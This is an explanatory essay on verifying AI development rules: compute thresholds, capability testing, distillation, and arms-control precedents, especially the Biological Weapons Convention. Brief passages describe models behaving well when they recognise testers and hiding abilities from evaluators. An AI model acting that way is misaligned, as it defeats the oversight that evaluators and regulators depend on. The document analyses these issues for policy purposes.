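# Can dangerous AI capabilities be governed at development rather than deployment?

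## What a rule on AI can apply to, and what it means to verify one

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns "frontier" models, which are general-purpose systems about as capable as any in existence. Some of these models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A government that wants to limit those abilities can regulate development, which covers everything a company does to create them, from early experiments through training to later adjustment. It can regulate holding, which is the possession of a finished model. Or it can wait and regulate deployment, when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, and what those outsiders then do with it.

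To enforce a rule at any of these points, someone must be able to find out who is breaking it, and outsiders can see far more at some points than at others.

### The stages of a model's life

A model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers. Computers set the weights during training by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the weights slightly. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A file of 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

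Making that file, by contrast, leaves physical evidence if the model is large. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and for the largest models it can reach about 10^26. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need some 8,000 years for that; 30,000 such chips need about three months. The developer, often with a cloud company that rents out the machines, therefore needs buildings, power lines and chip purchases. For this reason, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power as one of the most promising bases for verification. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. A rule at this stage could forbid training above some amount of compute, training without a licence, or training on certain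 data. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected data, can add abilities or remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so it leaves much fainter traces.

The same chips also perform inference, which is running a trained model to get answers. A page-long answer from the 500-billion-weight model takes very roughly a hundred-billionth of 10^26 operations, but a popular service produces so many answers that its data centre can look much like one that trains models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would forbid large-scale training while letting existing services run. Enforcing this requires distinguishing training from inference, so the draft proposes limits on how fast chips may exchange data, because training across many chips depends on that exchange.

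Once training ends, a model leaves almost no traces. It may be held by its developer, a cloud company that stores the file, a thief, or anyone who downloaded a copy, and a stored copy gives off no signal. A rule could forbid possessing the model, require holders to protect it, or order them to delete their copies. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, a group that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, points out that shutting down a public service ends the danger from that service's users, while a company that stops training still has weights that somebody can steal.

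Developers then use their models before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this period at weeks or months. The users are the company's own staff, and their use leaves traces in the company's data centres, as computations, and in logs that only the company keeps. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments cannot reliably tell which systems companies run internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety procedures. A rule could forbid internal use until the developer has tested the model, or require the developer to report on that use. European law already applies at this stage to some extent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that providers of the models it covers must assess and reduce systemic risks during development, before a model goes on the market. It is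 debatable whether the law covers a model that never leaves the company, and the paper gives the arguments on each side.

Deployment is the easiest stage to see, because the developer wants customers. A rule could forbid release until the model passes certain tests. The form of release matters because a developer can withdraw an online service, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The last stage is use by others, who may number in the millions. The provider of an online service logs their requests, but use on a private machine may leave no record until the harm appears. Rules at this stage mostly forbid acts, such as breaking into a computer network, regardless of the tool used.

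AI is dual-use, meaning that the same materials, equipment or knowledge can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them. Even an inspector with full access to the model's training might not know which use was intended.

### Verification as a chain of tasks

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. The practice comes mainly from arms control, and *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes clear definitions as one of the keys to its success. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, counts 124 definitions in START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. AI rules are far less precise. Some proposals would pause "recursive self-improvement",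 in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a programmer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline would already be in breach. Inspectors cannot judge such a case unless the rule's drafters have settled whether it counts.

Once the terms are defined, each party makes a declaration, a formal statement of its relevant sites, equipment or activities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how verification could then work for AI. In its scheme, owners and users of large computing clusters declare what they own and what they run on it, through technology that keeps the contents confidential. A party could cheat in four ways: lying about the work on a declared cluster, describing forbidden work truthfully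 and hoping nobody notices that it breaks the rule, running undeclared work on a declared cluster, or building a secret cluster. Verifiers need a check against each, because a rational cheat picks the least guarded option. A regime that catches 90% of violations by three of these routes and 10% by the fourth therefore offers only about 10% protection.

Examining only the products companies sell is not an adequate substitute. Baker and colleagues note that tests of public products miss a hidden disinformation operation or unsafe research use, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and make the product behave well. Their own scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Verifying anything smaller requires more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

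Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which is the collection of information, from verification, which is a political judgement about what that information means. The evidence is often ambiguous. For example, a data centre might draw more power than its declared work should need, and the operator might blame the cooling. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to such cases, from a request for clarification, through focused investigation, to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

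The last step is responding to a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can report a violator to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

### What counts as success

People who call a rule "unverifiable" may be applying any of three different standards. The most demanding is certainty that no violation exists. No regime has ever met it, for logical as much as technical reasons. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that evidence can prove a breach but never total compliance, because something may always remain hidden. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds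 are large and inspectors could go anywhere.

A second standard requires detection in time to react. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States in the 1980s, described it as detecting a militarily significant violation of the limits early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Nuclear inspection has a similar objective, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites as the timely detection of diverted "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA has set figures for these quantities, including 8 kilograms for plutonium, and inspectors do not have to show what missing material was for.

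AI has no accepted equivalent of the 8 kilograms. Baker and colleagues regard translating policy goals into technical limits as an unsolved problem. The deadline for detection is easier to work out. If the worry is that others could steal or copy a model, a verifier has to find the forbidden training run before it finishes, which may mean within a few months. Finding it a year later would be too late to prevent the model from being made, but could still help a government prepare its defences.

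Deterrence, the third standard, requires only enough risk of discovery to dissuade a would-be violator. UNIDIR holds that even low levels of verification can achieve this, since a cheat can never be sure of going unnoticed. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. Its chance of staying hidden for five years is about a third, which might put off a cautious government, but its chance of staying hidden for a six-month training run is nearly 90%. The same inspectors could therefore deter a long programme but be almost useless against a short one. They would also do little to deter a government that does not mind being caught.

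In the 1970s, arms controllers argued that timely detection and deterrence were enough. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told senators that the Soviets would face a "double bind" if they cheated, because violations small enough to hide would not matter militarily and violations large enough to matter would be detected. His reasoning assumed two arsenals so large that a few extra missiles changed little. It applies fairly well to training frontier models, which is inherently large in scale, but badly to a stolen copy because, as Baker and colleagues concede, a frontier model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

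Any check can also miss a violation or raise a false alarm about somebody innocent, and a treaty can fail if either happens too often. With a given method, catching more violations usually means raising more false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres hides forbidden training, and a test flags 90% of violators and 5% of everyone else. The test will probably catch the culprit, along with about 50 innocent sites, so fewer than one flagged site in fifty is guilty. Inspectors then have to investigate them all, and every inquiry costs money and strains goodwill. SIPRI adds that where the parties already distrust each other, an accusation leaves some taint of guilt even after a full explanation.

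### Two positions

Some people argue that governments should regulate how AI is used and leave its development alone. They say that writing code, buying chips and training a model are innocent activities that millions of people do in some form, and that a medical model may differ from a weapons model only in data that no outsider sees. Lorica's default is to apply existing laws to AI within each industry. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of most hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. In passages that Stephen Downes quotes, they say extraordinary controls act on anticipated harm and restrict people "who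 are not directly responsible for the harm".

Supporters of rules on development argue that rules on use come too late, because a thief can take the weights before release, an employee can secretly misuse the model, and the model itself may misbehave during training or testing. METR compares this with pathogen research, where laboratories must take strong security measures long before any deployment. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments in summer 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models had not been released to the public, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them. These incidents show a need for rules on development, but not that an outsider could verify compliance if a developer were determined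 to hide violations.

Specialists disagree widely about how feasible verification is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. For one approach, building the checks into the hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

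Biological weapons are the test case because governments have already tried a ban of this kind on a technology that is easy to hide. A 1925 treaty outlawed only the use of such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans developing and possessing them, but it has no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that the convention failed to detect, until defectors exposed it. Like a file of AI weights, a vial of bacteria is small and easy to copy, and the equipment that grows it also makes vaccines. The comparison is weaker in other respects, since culturing anthrax doesn't require anything like 30,000 scarce chips. The Soviet programme may have gone undetected because no inspector could have found it, which would support the first camp, or because nobody had the right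 to look.

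## What would be forbidden: purpose, capability or computing power

Even an inspector with the right to look anywhere needs to know what counts as a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention defines a breach by purpose. AI rules have mostly defined it instead by what a model can do or how much computation went into it. The definition determines what a verifier has to prove.

### The general purpose criterion

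The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. In Article I, as reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, states promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes masks and detectors. The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

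Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, because the ban depends on what an agent is for and how much of it there is. The article names no organism. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but it would breach the treaty by growing a crop fungus to ruin a neighbour's harvest, even if nobody had ever thought of that fungus as a weapon. The article does not list research among the forbidden acts, so a laboratory may study how a pathogen spreads, and the treaty does not define when study becomes development.

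The purpose test has lasted half a century, whereas a list of forbidden organisms would have gone out of date within a few years. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the test needs no rewriting for gene editing, automated laboratories or pathogens designed with AI, since all of these still involve biological agents that somebody holds for a purpose. States still dispute what the treaty covers. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop-eating insect from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands replied that the treaty did not cover insects.

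A drawback of the purpose test is that examining a material can't show whether holding it is lawful. Suppose a vaccine maker and a weapons team each keep a flask of the same anthrax strain. Both need it as seed stock, and the vaccine maker also needs it to check that the vaccine works against the real disease. Samples from the two flasks would look the same under a microscope and have the same genetic sequence, even though only the weapons team's flask breaches the treaty.

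The quantity of an agent gives some evidence of its purpose. If a vaccine maker's yearly output requires a few litres of culture and inspectors find several thousand, the words "no justification" suggest that the company should have to explain the excess. But the treaty gives no figures, and because bacteria multiply, a team that plans to produce a weapon later can keep only a small amount today. Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in equipment for spreading the agent, in orders and budgets, and in what the staff know. This is why a US State Department official told Congress, in International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001), that the treaty's language "hinges on intent".

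Bijl and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by grading conduct. Assessors would score a laboratory from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on the technical risk of its work, the quality of its management, its negligence and its openness, and could average the scores. A poor average would justify an investigation without proof of a hostile plan. The idea is sensible for careless laboratories but looks weaker against a disciplined weapons programme, which might have excellent safety committees and tidy records. If such a programme scored 1 on three indicators and 4 on openness, it would average 1.75, close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful but slightly careless.

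### Why purpose fits general models badly

An AI rule in the same form could forbid anyone to develop or hold a model of a kind that has no justification for peaceful purposes. The rule would cover some models. For example, a team that fine-tuned a model solely on attacks against hospital networks would have trouble giving a peaceful reason for it.

A rule against developing AI for harmful purposes would forbid almost no general-purpose models. A developer trains such a model on a vast range of text and code, and the model gains many abilities at once. It learns enough biology to help a hospital and possibly enough to help a poisoner, and the developer can truthfully say that it intended only the first. Investigators struggled with the Soviet biological weapons programme because its purpose was hidden, and knowing that purpose would have exposed it. With general-purpose AI, the developer's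 purpose is often innocent, and the danger comes from a later user, a thief or the model's own behaviour. Even perfect knowledge of developers' intentions would therefore clear most of the companies whose models worry people.

We also can't infer a model's purpose from quantity, as we might if someone held a thousand litres of a hazardous substance. One copy of the weights is enough for any purpose, and a second may just be a backup.

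Rules about a particular activity run into a related difficulty. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out plans for stronger AI law in California. These include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that description would not cover a project in which one employee approved one step. Broader wording, such as "with substantial AI assistance", might cover Lorica's programmer with the coding agent. A legislature can choose wording in between, but an inspector would then have to judge how much the humans contributed.

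### Testing for a dangerous capability

A rule on capability forbids developing, holding or releasing a model that can do a specified harmful thing, regardless of motive, or allows it only with strong safeguards. Some AI developers already set such limits for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon.

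To test for an ability like that, a company or a government institute usually starts with written questions and simulated tasks, because they are cheap. An experiment on people is more convincing. Testers break the dangerous project into its main steps, find harmless stand-ins for them, and recruit novices. They give the model to only some of the novices and measure how much it raises the success rate, which specialists call "uplift".

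Testing whether AI models help novices do dangerous biology takes a lot of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest published experiment of this kind in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. The tasks modelled the laboratory work behind making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which was no significant difference.

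That is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But so few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would more often than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their chances. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the developers had moved on to stronger models.

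Companies can't wait that long for every release, so they combine quicker tests with judgement. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models, had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An outside verifier would find it hard to reproduce Anthropic's conclusion, because whether a weapon counts as novel is a matter of expert opinion.

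A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model gives a working answer to some dangerous request 0.3% of the time. Testers who try 100 times have a 74% chance of seeing no working answer. A determined user who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one, though the user also has to recognise it.

Testers may also miss abilities that a model has. A model can refuse a request it could have carried out, and it may perform much better with better instructions, extra software tools or a little fine-tuning. The essay *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about a model from 2024, says that the British government's AI institute apparently received only shallow access before release. It warns that users, with far more time and techniques not yet invented, might later draw out abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers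 turn its safety filters down or off. A serious capability rule would have to guarantee that kind of access, which companies may resist.

Evidence that a model is safe also becomes harder to get as models improve. Companies justify releasing a model partly by putting an upper bound on its risk. If it fails a task that a weapon-maker would have to perform, it is probably not much use to one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tasks are left that models fail. Once a model passes every affordable test, the testers no longer have this evidence of safety. They can devise harder tests, but these approach the cost and delay of the novice trial, or start to resemble the forbidden work itself.

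A capability rule also has a timing problem, because a model can't be tested before it exists. Developers can test partly trained versions, and California's proposals call for independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. But by the time a test detects a forbidden capability, the weights that produced the result already exist, so the rule can only stop the developer from taking the next step.

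### Counting operations

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it must reserve the chips. Compute is counted in operations, which are the same in every country, so nobody has to agree on the meaning of a term like "novel". Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they would prefer international approval of a developer's full argument that its model is safe. They work with compute thresholds because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a standard for such arguments.

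The European Union and California have both written computing-power thresholds into law. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The total covers all computing meant to improve the model before release, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

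California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score.) A "frontier developer" must have used that much computing power on the model, or intend to, so a small company that adapts another company's giant model falls outside the definition. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

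The word "intend" makes motive relevant again, since a company halfway through a training run may or may not plan to cross the line. But this intention is much easier to check than a weapons scientist's, because it shows in chip reservations, electricity contracts and budgets.

Counting operations is an imperfect way to measure computing power. California's law counts integer and floating-point operations alike and doesn't distinguish between low- and high-precision arithmetic. A chip can do several low-precision operations in the time it takes to do one high-precision operation, so two companies could use the same machines for the same length of time and report quite different totals. Some legislators have turned to spending thresholds instead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover any firm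 that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Auditors know how to check spending, but a state-run laboratory in another country may not keep reliable accounts.

### How a compute line decays

The more serious problem is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods, data and designs. Analysts estimate the rate by placing models on a common scale of ability and using data on each model's compute to estimate statistically how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better software (Epoch AI, *Capabilities Index*). Ho and colleagues (2025) used this kind of analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year.

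If C0 is the compute that some level of ability requires today, the requirement after t years is

C(t) = C0 / 6^t

Its practical meaning is clearer in chips. Using the chip from the first section, which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a training run of about three months:

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for about three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
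| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 830 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 140 |

If a model sits exactly at California's computing-power threshold today, an equally capable model could be trained below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. After two years, even if chips do not improve, a verifier would have to find part of one building rather than an industrial complex.

The last row deserves less trust than the first two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that switches on only part of the model for each input saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, repeatedly dividing by six overstates how far the requirement falls. The formula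 also assumes that a would-be violator knows the best methods, which companies often keep secret. Finally, it assumes that the computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability falls as fast as that needed for ability in general, which nobody has shown for biology.

Still, Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which California's law also counts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, though he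 still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

This is awkward for California because most of those models are not "frontier models" under its law, although some were at the frontier in the ordinary sense. If even one of Anthropic's models passed the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer and would keep the duties that apply to the company. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, would not cover its other models. A company that advanced the frontier without ever passing 10^26 operations would not meet the law's definition at all. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 works better for now. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is well above it, and at the sixfold rate it would take about 11 months before an equally capable model could be trained below it. Kaplan did not say how many models, if any, are already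 below 10^25.

Kaplan's disclosure also bears on whether outsiders can check such a number. He said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. In backslashN's thread, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates from chip counts and prices, recalled a guess of 3 × 10^26 for a family of Claude models and now put several of them below 10^26. So a careful outsider with good public data was probably wrong by a factor of three or more. Under California's law, the Department of Technology is to favour definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. They can verify compute only if somebody gets access to the data centre or its records.

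The thread's original poster calls the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan would have published new training methods openly, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covers only most models, so Anthropic's strongest may well have used more compute. If one of those took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut that to a third, a copycat would still need 10^26, which is a large and visible project. These figures are guesses, but Nesov is right that a compute rule holds up for longer against abilities that only the very largest models have.

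### Distillation

A developer can also skip much of the work through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many thousands of questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains the student to respond similarly. The student does not have to discover good answers by trial and error because the teacher's developer has already done that work.

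Training a student this way takes little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). A student with 30 billion weights that learns from 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers needs 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10, or 1.8 × 10^21 operations, which is less than a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Even if the developer first trained the student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the total would be about 2.7 × 10^24, well below both legal thresholds. The EU also counts the computing power used to generate the teacher's answers, but that adds little. Training the teacher took far more, but that counts toward another developer's total.

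A student model trained by distillation usually stays weaker than its teacher, especially on problems unlike those it saw in training, and it can learn only from what the teacher outputs. If the teacher refuses to answer questions about pathogens, the student learns little from it about making them. Distillation is therefore a route to dangerous capabilities mainly where a strong model already exists and answers freely. The way to close that route is to control access to the strong model, since a threshold on the student's training compute does nothing to block it.

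### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Officials cannot run a novice trial on every model in the world. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations exempts nearly all developers at no cost to them and leaves a handful of projects for expensive tests. Few serious defenders of these thresholds claim that the number of operations measures danger.

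The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a precedent for using one test to define a ban and another to direct inspections. Its ban rests on purpose, much like the biological treaty's, but it also has lists of chemicals that determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. A chemical missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon. An AI law could similarly forbid a capability and use compute only to decide whom to examine first.

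A filter of this kind can catch some harmless models, since the next test will clear them, but it must not let dangerous ones through, because nobody will test them afterwards. A fixed line lets more dangerous models through over time, as the same abilities come to need less computing power. The defence therefore works only if legislators keep lowering the line, which is politically hard. Even a fixed line catches more companies as time passes. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected cheaper computing and growing investment to bring more models over 10^26. When a federal bill with a line at 10^25 circulated in October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a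 point about the burden, but a legislature that wanted to keep covering the abilities of today's 10^26 models would have to lower the line below 10^25 within about 15 months.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. If the number of chips needed falls sixfold each year, a one-year delay is enough for it to drop from 30,000 to 5,000. The European Commission can act faster by designating individual models, but only if it knows about them.

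OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after its first and longest stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more chips do, so a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improve, the way a compute limit does. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on this one. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a company could add considerable ability without changing the score. An inspector would also need the model itself, or a trusted way to run it on agreed text, whereas a compute limit might require only chip records.

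Another option is to limit the experiments that make training more efficient. California's definition counts the training of a particular model and does not mention the thousands of smaller runs that researchers use to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) favours rules on that research computing. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour can be human or AI. In this model, halving a company's research compute would slow its progress by about 27% if everything else stayed the same. Such rules would slow, but not stop, the efficiency gains that make a compute threshold outdated. They would also be harder to enforce than a limit on single large runs, because inspectors would have to account for everything a company's chips do.

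## Why the biological weapons ban has no inspectors

An inspector who had to account for everything a company's chips do would need very wide powers. Around 1970 and again in the 1990s, governments considered how much outside inspection of their biological work to allow, and both times they ended up with a treaty that has no inspectors.

### How the treaty lost its checks

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva on July 10, 1969. The draft, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces in full, would have banned the use and production of such weapons and any research aimed at producing them. A state that believed an enemy had attacked it with disease could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay. A state that suspected another of making or holding weapons had to go to the Security Council,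 which could then ask the Secretary-General to investigate.

Even this draft had no routine inspections. When a member of Parliament asked whether action could come before a complaint, the minister responsible, Fred Mulley, replied that no inspection beforehand could "guarantee no possible illicit manufacture was taking place" (Hansard, 1969). He rejected inspection because it could not provide certainty, but did not address whether inspectors might catch some violators or deter others.

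The Soviet Union submitted its own draft in March 1971. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, the United States submitted a draft on August 5 that was identical to one from the Soviet Union and six of its allies. The resulting treaty does not ban research or expressly ban use, and it gives the Secretary-General no role in investigating complaints. British ministers had fought for an express ban on use and a role for the Secretary-General. In Hansard (1971), the British government calls the result "the best available compromise" and warns that reopening the wording could put the whole treaty at risk.

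Neither superpower wanted inspections. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) explains that American officials thought giving up the weapons served the country's interests whatever others did, and expected negotiations over inspections to be slow and difficult. The Soviet Union generally preferred each state to rely on its own intelligence. Sweden and others asked for stronger checks but did not get them.

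### Complaints without an investigator

Without inspectors, the convention relies on Articles V and VI. Under Article V, states promise to consult each other about any problem. Under Article VI, a state can complain to the Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Soviet Union and the United States could each block an inquiry into itself because each had a veto as a permanent member of the Council.

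In 1987, the UN General Assembly revived part of the British plan by giving the Secretary-General a mandate to investigate reported use of chemical or biological weapons. The mandate does not cover secret production or stockpiles.

For 47 years no state filed a complaint under Article VI, even though the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations after an anthrax outbreak in 1979. Russia filed the first on October 24, 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (Arms Control Law, 2022) follows the case in detail. Russia had first taken its claims to a meeting under Article V, where most participating states rejected them. The meeting reached no finding because it worked by consensus and both the accuser and the accused had a say.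 Cuba's 1997 complaint about crop-eating insects, the only earlier use of that procedure, had also ended without a finding.

Russia then sent the Security Council a 309-page letter and a draft resolution. The resolution would have created a commission of all fifteen Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, with a deadline about five weeks away. The UN's disarmament office told the Council repeatedly that it knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia answered, correctly, that the office relied on Ukraine's own reports and could not check them.

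The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* reports that on November 2, Russia and China voted for the resolution, France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. Several members had reportedly worried about setting a precedent, since the treaty's parties had never agreed who should conduct such an investigation or what evidence a complaint needs. No inspection took place, so we can learn little from the case about whether biological inspections work. But putting the accusation to a vote of governments could not have proved an honest accuser's case, and it gave Ukraine no way to clear its name.

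### The draft protocol

In 1991 many of the treaty's parties wanted to negotiate proper checks on compliance. The United States blocked that and agreed only to a technical study by government experts, known as VEREX. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993, and VEREX's *Report* (1993) identifies 21 potential measures. The experts compared each measure against six criteria, according to FAS, and concluded that none could verify compliance on its own, because nearly all the relevant equipment and materials are dual-use. They also found that some measures, alone or combined, could strengthen the treaty.

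The Clinton administration shared the doubts about verification but thought greater openness could still deter violations. With American support, a special conference in 1994 set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, with a mandate to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" for a legally binding agreement (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group worked by consensus, and after six years it had a 343-page draft with many brackets around disputed wording. In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a 218-page compromise.

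Tóth's protocol would have worked in stages:

- Each state would make a yearly declaration of its defence work against biological weapons, its high-containment laboratories, its work with listed agents and toxins, and certain plants that grow microbes.
- A new international organisation would pick some of the declared sites at random and send visitors. They could not take samples, and the host state would control what they saw.
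- If a declaration seemed wrong, or a relevant site seemed to be missing, the organisation could seek a "clarification visit".
- A state that suspected a violation could request a challenge investigation, either of a particular facility or, in the field, of a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack. The organisation would have to approve it, and the host could still shield sensitive areas.

The random visits were meant to raise or remove suspicions, leaving proof to other methods. Suppose a government hid a weapons team inside a declared vaccine plant. Inspectors on a random visit might notice that the fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow, were much too large for the plant's sales. They could not swab the tanks for anthrax, but they could report the mismatch. Other states could then watch the plant with satellites and spies or request a challenge investigation.

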